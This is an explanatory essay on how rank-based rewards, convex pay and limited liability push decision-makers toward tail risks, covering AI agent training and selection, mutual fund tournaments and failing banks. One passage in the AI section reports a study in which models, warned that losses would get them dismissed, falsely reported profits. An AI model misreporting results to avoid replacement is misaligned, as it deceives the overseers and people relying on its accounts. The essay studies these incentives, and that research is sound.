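# Competitive incentives that push AI agents to take tail risks

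## How competition can reward rare, large losses

Tail risk is a small probability of a very large loss. Most of the time, its only visible effect is slightly higher income. For example, a seller of flood insurance collects premiums for years and then may owe more than their total in one bad season. Economists attribute much of this risk-taking with other people's money to how the risk-takers are paid. Someone who earns more for beating rivals, and who won't have to cover a disastrous loss, can profit from a strategy that does badly on average.

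AI developers now also use such comparisons. They train many AI agents (software systems that choose and carry out series of actions towards a goal) by scoring attempts against one another and keeping the versions that score best. Would an agent rewarded for beating others learn to accept rare disasters, as critics say some fund managers and bankers did?

### Pay with more upside than downside

Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, traced the problem in finance to a change in managers' incentives. Bank managers in the 1950s and 1960s earned a largely fixed salary, and depositors could withdraw their money if they suspected incompetence, so bankers were very conservative. The investment managers who later took over much of the business earn more when returns are high. High returns also attract new clients, while unhappy clients leave slowly. Clients and employers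 also compare these managers with their peers, so a manager can look better than others by taking a hidden risk that raises returns. Rajan argued that under periodic reporting, the easiest risks to hide are those that nearly always pay well but occasionally cause large losses. He based this argument on incentives and added that the size of the effect still needed study.

Several ideas are at work in that argument, and they can come apart.

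A *tournament* is a scheme that rewards rank among competitors rather than absolute results. A *convex payoff* is a reward that rises faster with success than it falls with failure, so a wider spread of outcomes raises its average. For example, a fund manager might keep a fifth of any gain and bear none of any loss. If the fund gains or loses 10 on a coin toss, the manager gains 1 on average and the clients lose 1. *Limited liability* is a limit on what the decision-maker can lose, with others bearing the rest. In this example, the manager's limit is zero. *Risk-shifting* is when the manager changes the riskiness of the portfolio in response to the pay scheme, at the expense of the people whose money (or, in other settings, safety) is at stake.

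Not every tournament has a convex payoff, and tournaments with different payoffs can reward different gambles. One large prize for the winner makes the reward rise steeply at the top of the ranking, while a rule that fires whoever comes last and treats everyone else alike makes the reward change only at the bottom.

### The cut-off

The basic result needs only one formula. Suppose a contestant's score follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the usual measure of spread, and suppose the contestant wins if the score exceeds a cut-off c. The chance of winning is

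1 − Φ((c − m)/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. If m lies below c, the fraction is positive, and raising s shrinks it towards zero, so the chance of winning goes up. If m lies above c, the fraction is negative, raising s again pulls it towards zero, and the chance of winning goes down. With a mean of 0 and a cut-off of 1, doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 lifts the chance from 16% to 31%. With the cut-off at −1, the same doubling cuts it from 84% to 69%.

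In a contest, each contestant has to beat a cut-off set by its rivals' scores. If only one in ten equally able contestants wins, the cut-off is well above the average score, and a contestant with more variable results has a better chance of reaching it. The reverse is true if nine in ten win, because the cut-off is then well below average. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, found that contestants should prefer the riskier distribution when fewer than half of them win and the safer one when more than half do, whatever the others choose. They found a parallel result for correlation, with contestants doing better if their results differ from their rivals' when few win and if they move with their rivals' when many win. Rajan worried about herding for a related reason, that a manager who holds the same tail risk as everyone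 else will not fall behind them when the loss occurs.

The formula also applies when a contestant's position changes during the contest. In *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004) advise maximum variability from a weak position, such as a poor score in earlier rounds, and minimum variability from a strong one. This pattern may not hold when rivals react to each other. In *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints*, Basak and Makarov modelled fund managers who cannot bet on falling prices, and in their equilibrium the managers ahead at mid-year hold the more volatile portfolios.

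Greater spread also weakens the incentive to work hard when contestants choose their effort. In the formula, effort that raises m by one unit raises the chance of winning by φ((c − m)/s)/s, where φ is the height of the bell curve. In a close contest, that gain shrinks as s grows because luck decides more of the outcome. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002), workers choose both effort and risk, and the only equilibrium has too much risk and little effort. Giving the top prize to the most moderate output instead of the highest could sustain less risk and more effort.

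### Long shots and hidden tail strategies

So far, risk has meant the spread of a bell curve, which is symmetric. Real gambles are often lopsided, in one of two ways. A *long shot* usually loses a little and occasionally wins a lot, like a lottery ticket. A *hidden tail strategy* almost always does slightly better than a safe one but on rare occasions does disastrously worse, so it usually looks good over a short record. Different kinds of contest reward these two gambles, though people tend to call both "excessive risk".

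Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Winning ways*, worked out how contestants distribute their scores when all have the same average and may choose any distribution with no score below zero. Suppose there are four contestants with an average of 9, and F(x) is the probability that a given rival scores below x. In equilibrium, the chance of a prize must rise in a straight line with the score, because otherwise someone could gain by moving probability from one score to another. If only the top scorer wins, a contestant must beat all three rivals, so F(x)³ = x/36. Half the scores are then below 4.5, and a few are as high as 36. If only the bottom scorer loses, a contestant must beat at least one rival, so 1 − (1 − F(x))³ = x/12. Half the scores are then above 10.5, none exceeds 12, and about one in eleven is below 3.

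The winner-take-all contest thus produces long shots, while the elimination contest produces many decent results and a few terrible ones, the same lopsided pattern as a hidden tail strategy. The cut-off result's reassuring conclusion, that contestants take no risk when most of them survive, therefore depends on the bell-curve assumption. When contestants can choose the shape of their gambles, they choose ones that lean towards rare wins if fewer than half of them can succeed, and towards rare losses if more than half can.

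Fang and colleagues tested this on 336 students at Wuhan University in early 2023. Each student built a score distribution by placing 100 markers, each worth one percentage point of probability, on the numbers 0 to 50, with the average score limited to at most 9. The computer then drew a score from each distribution and awarded prizes by rank, over 20 rounds. Skewness is positive when a distribution has rare high scores and negative when it has rare low ones. When one of four students took the large prize, average skewness was 0.40, against a predicted 1.06. When all but the worst took the same prize, it was −0.97, against a predicted −1.06. Both results were in the predicted direction, but the students came much closer to the prediction when it involved rare low scores. Under a milder scheme that still favoured the top, the theory predicted distributions with rare high scores, but the students'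 distributions were not clearly skewed that way.

*Skewing the odds* (Noe and Fang, 2015), an earlier paper from the same line of work, finds that contestants with no hope of winning do not always gamble. When contestants differ enough in ability, the weak ones choose low-variance scores that never top those of the strong.

It matters that scores in these models cannot fall below zero. Without that limit, a contestant could get an almost certain good score in exchange for an ever rarer and larger loss. The size of the loss would not affect the ranking, because a contestant in last place ranks the same with a score of −1 or −100.

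For example, a safe policy might earn 1.00 every time, while a tail policy earns 1.05 with probability 0.99 and loses 100 with probability 0.01. The table compares both with a long-shot policy that has the same average payoff as the safe one.

| Policy | Usual result | Rare result | Average | Chance of beating the safe policy once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.00 (always) | none | 1.00 | – |
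| Tail | 1.05 (99%) | −100 (1%) | about 0.04 | 99% |
| Long shot | 0.95 (99%) | 5.95 (1%) | 1.00 | 1% |

The tail policy gives up about 96% of the average result but wins 99% of single comparisons. The cut-off formula would greatly underestimate that win rate. The tail policy's standard deviation is about 10, and a normal distribution with that spread and a mean of 0.04 would beat 1.00 only 46% of the time. The tail policy wins more often because its results are skewed, which the standard deviation does not measure.

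Comparing policies over more rounds reduces the tail policy's chance of coming out ahead, but slowly. If a judge adds up results over twelve rounds, the tail policy still comes out ahead 89% of the time, which is the chance of twelve rounds without a disaster. That chance falls to 50% at about 69 rounds. Relative to the safe policy, one disaster loses as much as 2,020 good rounds gain.

Limited liability can also make this policy attractive, even without a rival. Suppose the decision-maker receives zero when the disaster occurs, instead of bearing the loss of 100. That person then receives 1.04 on average from the tail policy and 1.00 from the safe one. Removing the temptation would require the decision-maker to bear at least 3.95 of the loss. Because competition for rank and limited liability can each encourage the gamble separately, removing one can leave the other in place.

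### Optimization, selection and instructions

It is hard to tell which mechanism led a person to gamble. A fund manager who holds hidden tail risk may have reasoned about rank, may have picked up the habit from years of bonuses, or may be one of those who have not yet suffered the large loss that drove others out of the business. Studies of mutual fund managers who compete for annual rank, and of banks close to insolvency, show how people and firms behave under such incentives but do not fully separate these explanations. The explanations are easier to distinguish for an AI agent, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

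Optimization changes an agent's behaviour step by step towards whatever raises its reward, even if the agent doesn't know it has rivals. It favours the safe policy if the reward is the average result and training includes enough disasters to estimate that average, but it favours the tail policy if the reward is for winning a single comparison. Rewards now used for language models fall somewhere between these two. *F-GRPO* (2026) describes a common one, which takes the reward for each rollout (one complete attempt at a task), subtracts the average for the whole group of attempts, and divides by the group's standard deviation. This compares each attempt with its peers, but unlike a pure ranking, it still takes the size of a loss into account.

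Even without competition, reinforcement-learning agents that hedge options might take risks because of a flawed risk measure. Their developers train them to minimise a chosen measure of risk, and if it overlooks some losses, an agent could learn to risk those losses. *Is the difference between deep hedging and delta hedging a statistical arbitrage?* (2024) examines whether such agents speculate by exploiting the structure of the measure.

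*Selection* means testing several agents, keeping the best scorers and discarding the rest, whatever produced the scores. Here nothing about an individual agent has to change. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, studied selection in this pure form, as a model of biological evolution. Nature sorts a large population into groups, each member draws a result from the lottery that its genes prescribe, and the best in each group fills the next generation with copies of itself. One might expect this to breed gamblers of every kind. In groups of two it does not. A lottery that pays 1.5 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise beats a sure 1 two times in three, so it spreads. A lottery that pays 2.5 with probability 1/3 and 0.25 otherwise has the same average and loses to the sure 1 two times in three, so it dies out. Pairwise contests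 favour frequent small wins and work against long shots. (The ordering even runs in a circle: the long shot beats the frequent small winner five times in nine.)

As groups grow, the outcome depends more on the top of the distribution, and Dekel and Scotchmer showed that in large enough groups selection favours the lottery with more probability at the highest scores. In the table, the tail policy wins more than its share against safe policies in a group of any size, because its ordinary score of 1.05 beats their 1.00. A single long shot among safe policies wins 1% of the time, which exceeds its fair share only when the group has more than a hundred members. In groups of about 650 or more, long shots win more than their share against safe policies however common the long shots are. A developer who compares agents two at a time therefore selects for different behaviour than one who keeps the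 best of a thousand.

Keeping only one winner from the whole population can also fail to favor a better gamble over a worse one. Dekel and Scotchmer compared a lottery that pays 1 or 2 with equal chance to one that pays 0 or 2. The first is plainly better, but in a large population the winner almost always scores 2, so the lower payoff hardly affects which lottery survives. The two then alternate in dominating the population, for roughly equal periods.

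Selection gets worse still if the candidates can choose their risks. In *Risk Taking in Selection Contests*, Hvide and Kristiansen (2000) modelled contests in which more able and less able contestants choose between a safe result and a gamble for the highest score. Suppose half the contestants are able, and gambles succeed 30% of the time for able contestants and 20% for weaker ones. With two contestants, both types play safe, and an able one wins 75% of contests. With a very large number, at least one gamble is bound to succeed, so nobody can win by playing safe. Everybody gambles, and the share won by able contestants falls to 60%. Hvide and Kristiansen also found that a more able pool of entrants can worsen selection, because it too pushes contestants towards risk. Their contestants choose risks deliberately, which an AI agent being tested may not do, so the simpler model of Dekel and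 Scotchmer is probably a better guide to most present-day selection of agents.

An agent may also gamble by *reacting to rank or threats described in its instructions*. A language model told that it is trailing, or that the operator will replace it after another loss, might respond as people do in its training text, even if nobody trained it in a contest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race in which unsafe moves brought faster progress and a growing chance of losing everything at the end. Players who fell behind tended to choose unsafe moves more often, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis after the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) put language models in the same game and found that responses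 to race position differed from model to model. Some models could recite the rules but still lost track of the state of play, which makes it hard to interpret their moves as a considered response to rank.

In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), four models acting as a company's financial manager read that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. All four reported the accounts correctly in profitable years but sometimes reported a false profit in years of loss. The threat led to misconduct that is not quite gambling, because a false report hides a loss that has already happened. Trading contests, and games in which an agent faces elimination or ruin, test risk-taking more directly because the model has to choose among bets.

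## Mutual fund managers competing for annual rank

A mutual fund pools money from many investors, who can buy shares in it or cash them in, and invests the pool in stocks or other assets. Decades of published returns show how fund managers' investments performed. The company that runs a fund usually charges a percentage of the assets, so it earns more when new money arrives. Magazines and rating services rank funds by their return over the calendar year. In the 1990s, economists began to treat the industry as an annual tournament and to ask whether managers who were behind at mid-year took more risk in the rest of the year.

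### How money follows rank

Sirri and Tufano (1998), in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, measured how investors responded to rank in 690 American stock funds between 1971 and 1990. They defined a fund's flow as the growth in its assets beyond what its own return accounts for:

flow = [A₁ − A₀(1 + R)] / A₀

where A₀ and A₁ are the assets at the start and end of the year and R is the return. They ranked each fund from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) among funds with the same objective, then estimated how steeply the next year's flow rose with rank. In the top fifth of funds the slope was 1.63, so a fund ten percentiles higher drew extra money worth about 16% of its assets. In the middle three-fifths the slope was 0.17, and in the bottom fifth it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A fund that came last attracted about as much money as one at the 20th percentile.

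Missing data could produce that flat bottom, because most of the sample consisted of funds that survived to 1990. If investors had pulled their money out of the worst funds and those funds had then closed, the records would not show it. To check this, Sirri and Tufano repeated the analysis for 1987 to 1990, when they also had records of 58 funds that closed. They counted each closure as a loss of all assets and still found the asymmetry.

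With these slopes, a fund company can gain from a gamble that does not improve the fund's expected rank. The table applies the slopes to gambles equally likely to move a fund up or down, with the slope in the bottom fifth treated as zero. Changes in flow are in percentage points of the fund's assets.

| Starting percentile | Size of the gamble | Change in flow if it succeeds | Change in flow if it fails | Average change |
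|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80th | 10 percentiles | +16.3 | −1.7 | +7.3 |
| 50th | 10 percentiles | +1.7 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 50th | 40 percentiles | +21.4 | −5.1 | +8.2 |
| 10th | 10 percentiles | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gamble helps only if it can lift the fund into the top fifth. A fund on the edge of that group gains from a small bet, while a fund in the middle needs a large one. Sirri and Tufano compared this payoff to a call option, a contract that gains value when a price rises but can lose no more than it cost. They also found that the gamble may reduce the new money a fund attracts. Funds whose monthly returns had a standard deviation one percentage point higher drew about 1 percentage point less new money, although that estimate was only marginally significant.

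A manager's incentive to take risk depends on the fund's year-to-date return and does not simply grow as the fund falls behind. *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1995) estimated how investor flows responded to fund performance for growth funds and growth-and-income funds from 1982 to 1992. The estimated relationship gave managers reason to raise risk at some year-to-date returns and to lower it at others. The paper then compared the stocks that funds held in September and December, and found that managers had changed the riskiness of their portfolios in line with those incentives.

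### Mid-year losers in monthly and daily data

In the best-known test, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996, *Of Tournaments and Temptations*) studied 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991. For each fund and year, they divided the volatility (standard deviation) of monthly returns in the later part of the year by that in the earlier part. A ratio above 1 means the fund became riskier.

They then sorted the funds into four cells by whether a fund was a winner or a loser so far and whether its volatility ratio was high or low. If rank had no bearing on risk, each cell would hold about 25% of the observations. The tournament hypothesis predicts more than 25% in the cells for losers with high ratios and winners with low ones. Brown and colleagues found this pattern, with mid-year losers raising volatility more than mid-year winners did. The difference grew as the industry expanded and investors became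 more aware of fund performance.

That growth over time is useful evidence, since rankings can tempt managers only if investors act on them. It also means the result depends heavily on part of the sample. In an early draft of *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2011) report that winners and losers both raised risk in the Brown data, and that the gap between them appeared only in the later years. The test also counts funds instead of measuring the size of their gambles, so many small adjustments could produce the same result as a few reckless ones.

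Monthly returns give imprecise estimates of volatility. If returns are independent and normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from six monthly returns has a typical error of about 32%. Using the 125 or so daily returns from the same six months reduces the error to about 6%. *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) found that the effect disappeared when volatility was measured from daily returns.

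Busse attributed the discrepancy to autocorrelation, the tendency of one day's return to predict the next. If daily returns have variance v and neighbouring days have correlation ρ, with no correlation between days further apart, the variance of an n-day return is

nv[1 + 2ρ(n − 1)/n]

If the autocorrelation of daily returns, ρ, is zero, monthly variance is n times daily variance. If ρ is 0.1 and the month has 21 trading days, monthly volatility is 9% higher for the same daily volatility. A constant autocorrelation would cancel out of the ratio between the two parts of the year. But if it rises during the year, and more for losing funds than for winning ones, losing funds will appear to take more risk in the monthly data even though no manager has changed anything.

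Chen and colleagues agreed in their 2011 draft that monthly data distort the comparison and that daily data are better, but they disputed that the 1996 result was an artefact. In their own sample, the distortion made funds appear to reduce risk, and they argued that correcting for it would, if anything, strengthen the original finding.

Schwarz (2012) raised a different statistical objection, which Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan also had to address in *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*. Volatility tends to return to its usual level after an unusually high or low period. In a rising market, the riskiest funds are likely to lead at mid-year, and if their volatility then falls, they appear to be protecting their lead. In a falling market, the riskiest funds are more likely to trail, and the same fall in volatility makes them appear cautious.

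One way to avoid these problems is to examine what funds own. *The effect of holdings data frequency on conclusions about mutual fund management* (Elton, Gruber and colleagues, 2009) used monthly holdings of 215 American stock funds between 1994 and 2005 and found the reverse of the tournament pattern, with early winners increasing risk and early losers reducing it. Only a minority of funds reported holdings every month, but they earned about the same risk-adjusted returns as similar funds that reported quarterly.

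The pattern is also less consistent among funds that invest globally or outside the United States. In *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Melton, Zorn and DeFusco repeated the four-cell test on these funds for 1989–1997, dividing the year at five points from April to August. Global funds showed the predicted pattern only with the April division, and international funds only with the August one. Among international growth funds, most of the significant results were in the opposite direction. Melton and colleagues suggested that investors buy these funds to diversify and pay less attention to rank. That explanation would fit the incentive account, but the weak results alone cannot establish it.

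*Fund Family Tournament and Performance Consequences*, by Zhang, Ding and colleagues, examines British stock funds from 2001 to 2010. When funds were compared with all others in their market segment, mid-year losers raised risk more than winners, as Brown and colleagues had found, but when they were compared only with funds run by the same company, the winners raised it more. These companies were small, with four funds on average and never more than eleven, so a manager could watch and respond to each rival. Kempf and Ruenzi (2008) had also found that winners raised risk more in small American fund families, while in large ones the losers took more risk.

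### When the leader takes the risk

A fund manager who is ahead may take large risks even when managers are competing for rank. Basak and Makarov explain why using a model with one risky stock and one safe bond that have the same expected return. Managers cannot sell short (bet on falling prices). The new money a fund attracts is a convex function of the gap between its final performance and the industry average, so a manager who does not mind risk wants that gap to be as variable as possible.

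Suppose a fund has turned each dollar into r by mid-year and puts a share α of its wealth in the stock. The industry as a whole has turned each dollar into r̄ and holds a share ᾱ in the stock, whose return has standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of the gap is then

σ|rα − r̄ᾱ|

A fund that puts everything in the bond gets a spread of σr̄ᾱ. Putting everything in the stock gives a spread of σ(r − r̄ᾱ) when r is larger than r̄ᾱ, so the stock is the better gamble if r exceeds 2r̄ᾱ. Suppose r̄ is 1 and ᾱ is one half. A fund with r = 1.1 chooses the stock, which gives it a spread of 0.6σ, compared with 0.5σ from the bond. A fund with r = 0.9 chooses the bond, because the stock would give it only 0.4σ. The leader has more money to put at risk, while the trailing fund can stand out more by avoiding the stock.

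The trailing manager in this model is still gambling, because holding bonds while half the industry's money is in stocks is a bet that the market will do badly, even though the fund's own returns look safe. Basak and Makarov argue that Busse's results are therefore consistent with a tournament. They also show that leaders may still take more risk when managers can sell short, provided the desire to attract new money outweighs their dislike of risk. For more cautious managers, volatility may be unrelated to mid-year performance or may fall as performance improves.

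This saves the tournament account but makes it harder to test. If losing managers can chase rank by either raising or cutting volatility, a fund's total volatility isn't enough to tell whether its manager is doing so. A better measure is *tracking error*, the variability of the gap between a fund's return and that of its rivals or an index.

The current version of *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) models managers who choose independent risks and compete for a single prize, which goes to the fund with the best final return. In the last stage, every trailing manager takes as much risk as possible. The leader plays safe only if the lead is large enough, because with two or more rivals there is a good chance that one of them gets lucky.

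A leader benefits from playing safe only when the lead exceeds a cut-off. Suppose a leader faces two tied rivals whose final-stage results each have a standard deviation of 1. If the lead is tiny and the leader takes no risk, the leader wins only when both rivals draw below zero, which happens 25% of the time. Taking the same risk as the rivals raises the chance to about 33%. With a lead of 1, playing safe wins 71% of the time and taking full risk wins 63%. Managers also take maximum risk at the start because they can later protect a large early lead.

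To test the model, Chen and colleagues used daily returns for 58,419 fund-years between 1999 and 2022, covering 288 annual contests among funds with similar styles. They classed the top fifth of funds at the end of June as leaders and the bottom fifth as trailers. In the second half of a typical year, the middle group reduced annualised volatility by 1.98 percentage points. Leaders cut theirs by 0.42 points more than that, and trailers by 0.34 points more.

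Leaders ended up taking slightly less risk than trailers, as in the 1996 study, but not because the trailers gambled. Both groups cut risk, and leaders cut it by only about 0.08 points more, when average volatility was 20%. The size of the lead matters more. Chen and colleagues estimated that an extra ten-point lead goes with a further cut of 6.3 points, but few funds ever have such a lead. The median leader was only 1.5 points above the threshold for the top fifth, and 95% of leaders were within 3.4 points of it. The estimate implies that a leader 3.4 points above the threshold would cut risk by a little over 1 point more than the median leader.

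Leaders cut risk by more later in the year, as the model predicts, and the reduction reached 0.82 points when measured in December. The model also predicts that trailers would keep taking as much risk as possible, but they did not. Chen and colleagues suggest that the trailers may have feared for their jobs.

### Bonuses and the fear of dismissal

If managers gamble because money chases top performers, they should gamble less when money responds less strongly. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* (2010) finds that flows became less sensitive to high performance after 2000, which made the payoff less convex. Before 2000, low performers took more risk towards the end of the year, but afterwards they did not. Their risk-shifting was also weaker when funds did well on average and when returns differed less between funds, conditions under which top funds attracted less money.

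This is some of the better evidence for the tournament account because the incentive and the behaviour changed together. But other things changed over the same period, and Busse had already failed to find the behaviour in data from before 2000. The incentive also persisted. In the 2024 data from Chen and colleagues, the top 5% of funds still grew by nearly 12% from new money over the following year, and flows still rose most steeply in the top fifth.

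A fund's manager may care less about flows than the fund company does, because investors pay the company and the company pays the manager. Lee and colleagues cite a survey of contracts in which more than 98% of portfolio managers had variable pay, and for more than 79% it depended on beating a stated benchmark, usually a market index. These managers get a bonus if they beat the benchmark and aren't penalized if they fall short. Their payoff is convex, but they aren't in a tournament, since all of them could beat their benchmarks in the same year.

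The bonus creates its own pattern of temptation. Suppose a manager earns a share of any return above the benchmark, and the final gap between fund and benchmark follows a bell curve with mean d and standard deviation s. The average outperformance that counts towards the bonus is

dΦ(d/s) + sφ(d/s)

where Φ and φ are the bell curve's cumulative probability and height, as before. Raising s by a small amount adds φ(d/s) times that amount, which is largest when d is zero. For a manager level with the benchmark, doubling s from 2 points to 4 raises the average from 0.8 points to 1.6. For a manager expecting to finish 6 points ahead, or 6 points behind, the same doubling adds only about 0.1. Risk is therefore most valuable to managers close to the benchmark, not to those who are far behind.

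Lee and colleagues studied 3,265 American stock funds between 2000 and 2013 and found that funds close to their benchmark at mid-year increased volatility the most. The effect was strongest where the manager's contract named a clear benchmark, and it was absent where pay did not depend on performance. When the researchers assigned benchmarks to funds at random, distance from the benchmark no longer predicted changes in volatility. Measures of the incentive created by investor flows were no longer statistically significant once the analysis included distance from the benchmark. Managers who owned more of their own fund shifted risk less, as one would expect if bearing losses discourages risk-taking.

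Lee and colleagues compared funds that had performance pay with otherwise similar funds that did not, to argue that contracts caused the behaviour. Matching can only account for characteristics that researchers observe, and a company that expects to employ bolder managers might also choose different contracts. Even so, a benchmark bonus fits the details of these results better than a race for rank does.

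Fear of dismissal, however, can discourage managers from taking risks. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009), whose work Lee and colleagues describe, found that managers' risk-shifting changed over time with the risk of losing their jobs. Zhang and colleagues report a similar pattern within British fund families. When the market was falling, managers who were behind at mid-year raised risk less than those who were ahead. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the trailing managers' greater worry about their jobs.

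The threat of dismissal does not always make managers cautious. Lee and colleagues found more risk-taking among funds that were extremely far behind, where an ordinary year would probably not have saved the manager. These managers resemble the contestants in the opening section who are far below the cut-off. The threat may encourage caution when moderate results would be enough to keep the job, but gambling when only an exceptional result would be.

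### What risk-shifting costs investors

A manager might raise risk for a good reason, such as spotting better opportunities. Huang, Sialm and Zhang (2009), in *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance*, examined how investors fared afterwards, using the holdings of 2,335 American stock funds between 1980 and 2006. For each fund, they calculated how volatile its current portfolio would have been over the previous 36 months and subtracted the volatility of its actual returns over those months. A positive result means the fund now holds a riskier portfolio than before. Because both figures cover the same months, a general rise in market volatility is not mistaken for a manager's decision to take more risk.

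The funds that had increased risk most later earned 2.6% a year less than expected, after adjustment for market exposure and three other common influences on stock returns. Funds with stable risk fell short by 0.7%. The gap of about 1.9 percentage points makes it unlikely that managers were generally taking advantage of good opportunities.

Funds with higher expense ratios gain more from extra assets, and they were more likely to raise their volatility sharply. Among funds with above-median expense ratios, 14.7% raised their volatility by more than 2.5 percentage points, and those that did underperformed by 2.9% a year. Among cheaper funds, 10.5% did so, and they underperformed by 1.2% a year. This supports the view that incentives were involved, although expensive funds may also employ less able managers.

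The poor results came mainly from funds that concentrated on particular companies or industries. Funds that reduced their cash or bought stocks that move more with the market suffered only mild declines. This is consistent with managers chasing rank, since a bet on a few companies separates a fund from its rivals more than extra exposure to the market they all hold. The losses were concentrated in funds that traded little, so trading costs do not seem to be the main reason for them. Using the same method, Lee and colleagues estimate that risk shifting linked to managers' contracts costs investors about $26 billion a year.

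The British results are less clear. Zhang and colleagues found that, within fund families, winners who took more risk went on to do better than losers in risk-adjusted returns but worse in the returns investors received. They interpret the better risk-adjusted returns as a sign of skill. The returns investors received may matter more to a client who bought the fund after a good first half.

### Volatility and hidden tails

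Almost all of these studies measure risk by volatility, which does not distinguish a balanced bet from a long shot. Either can lift a fund into the top fifth, which attracts the most new money. A rise in volatility among funds with a chance of getting there is therefore consistent with managers taking long shots, but it could also come from balanced bets.

The tail policy in the opening section earns the same amount every time until its first disaster, so its record up to then shows no volatility. A manager who switched to such a policy in July would look more cautious by December. The lower volatility that Chen and colleagues found among leaders and trailers could therefore reflect real caution or, in some cases, a move towards risks that had not yet shown up. In the Wuhan experiment, students who only had to avoid last place chose scores that were usually decent and occasionally terrible,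 which is a reason not to assume that frightened managers avoid tail risks.

Investor flows would also reward tail risk. Suppose a fund at the 80th percentile can take a risk that lifts it to the 85th in 99 years out of 100 and drops it to last place in the other. With Sirri and Tufano's slopes, the rise increases flows by about 8 percentage points and the fall reduces them by about 10, so the average gain is still about 8 points a year. A disaster would cost more than an ordinary last place, because the loss would shrink the assets on which the company charges fees and more investors might leave. But it would have to cost about 800 points of flow to cancel the gain, and a fund can't lose more than 100% of its assets.

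To test whether investors respond to lopsided returns, Sirri and Tufano added the skewness of a fund's past monthly returns to their analysis. They found no significant effect on flows in any version, so investors did not visibly penalise records that leaned towards rare losses. If a fund's rare loss had not yet happened, its past returns would not have shown investors that risk.

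## Banks close to insolvency

A bank's shareholders have limited liability, so once losses have used up their investment, further losses fall on the bank's depositors and lenders, or on whoever guarantees their money. *Gambling for resurrection* means taking a bad bet in that position because a win would save the bank and a loss would cost its owners nothing more. The owners of a failing bank have this reason to gamble even without rivals, unlike fund managers competing for annual rank.

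### An option on the bank's assets

Suppose a bank owes 105 and holds assets worth 100. It can keep the assets safe or make a bet that is equally likely to leave them worth 115 or 75.

| Choice and result | Assets | Shareholders receive | Creditors receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe choice | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Bet succeeds | 115 | 10 | 105 |
| Bet fails | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Average of the bet | 95 | 5 | 90 |

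The bet loses 5 on average, but shareholders gain 5 because creditors lose 10. Jensen and Meckling (1976) gave an early model of this conflict between shareholders and creditors, which can arise in any firm with debts. If assets are worth V and debts are D, shareholders receive V − D or zero, whichever is larger. This is the payoff of a call option on the firm's assets, so a wider spread of V can raise shareholders' average payoff even when the average of V falls.

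The temptation to gamble is strongest when a bank is on the edge of insolvency. Suppose banks with different starting assets can each make this bet, which adds 15 or subtracts 25. With assets of 105, shareholders get nothing if the bank plays safe and 7.5 on average if it bets. With assets of 120, they get an average of 15 either way, and with more than that they prefer the bank to play safe. With assets of 90 or less, they would get nothing even if the bank won, so only a bet with a larger but less likely gain could help them.

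Creditors who expected such a bet would charge more interest or withdraw their money, but deposit insurance removes much of their reason to do so. Merton (1977) showed that the insurance works like a put option, a contract that pays out when an asset falls below a set value. If the insurer guarantees all 105, it pays 5 after the safe choice and either nothing or 30 after the bet, which averages 15. Depositors receive 105 in every case. As DeGennaro, Lang and Thomson (1991) point out in *Troubled Savings and Loan Institutions*, a flat insurance premium makes the problem worse, because a riskier institution gets a more valuable guarantee at the same price.

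Shareholders also have little reason to put in new money. If they added 5 to the bank in the table and it avoided risk, its assets would rise to 105, all of which would go to creditors. The theory therefore predicts that a nearly insolvent bank will take more risk, avoid issuing shares, pay dividends while it can and bid for deposits.

### The savings and loan crisis

The belief that failing banks gamble comes largely from the American savings and loan associations of the 1980s. These lenders, also known as thrifts, funded long-term, fixed-rate mortgages with short-term deposits. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at American banks, describes what followed in *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*.

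By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent. Closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, roughly four times the reserves of the thrifts' government insurer. Regulators and Congress instead allowed them to stay open, lowered capital requirements (the minimum cushion of owners' money), loosened accounting rules and let thrifts lend developers the full appraised value of a project.

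Over the next three years the industry's assets grew by 56%, more than twice the rate at banks. Fast-growing thrifts attracted deposits by paying above-market interest, often through brokers. Mortgage loans fell from 78% of the industry's assets in 1981 to 56% in 1986, as thrifts put money into property development, junk bonds, casinos and windmill farms. The crisis eventually cost about $160 billion.

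The difference between $25 billion and $160 billion can't be attributed to gambling alone. The FDIC also describes fraud, inexperienced new owners and a collapse in south-western property prices, and rising interest rates had caused the first wave of insolvencies. *Capital forbearance and thrifts* narrows the comparison to 996 thrifts that already fell short of capital standards at the end of the 1970s. Delaying closure still cost significantly more than prompt closure would have, but the extra cost includes other losses as well as those from gambles.

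To see what undercapitalised thrifts did with the extra time, DeGennaro and colleagues followed the 300 largest thrifts whose net worth was below 5% of assets at the end of 1979. Ten years later, only 39, or 13%, had rebuilt their net worth to that level. The thrifts that recovered had looked much like the others in 1979, but by the mid-1980s they held fewer land loans and junk bonds. They had also grown more slowly, by 28% a year against 37%. After 1985, the thrifts that did not recover held nearly five times as many brokered deposits per dollar of assets as those that did.

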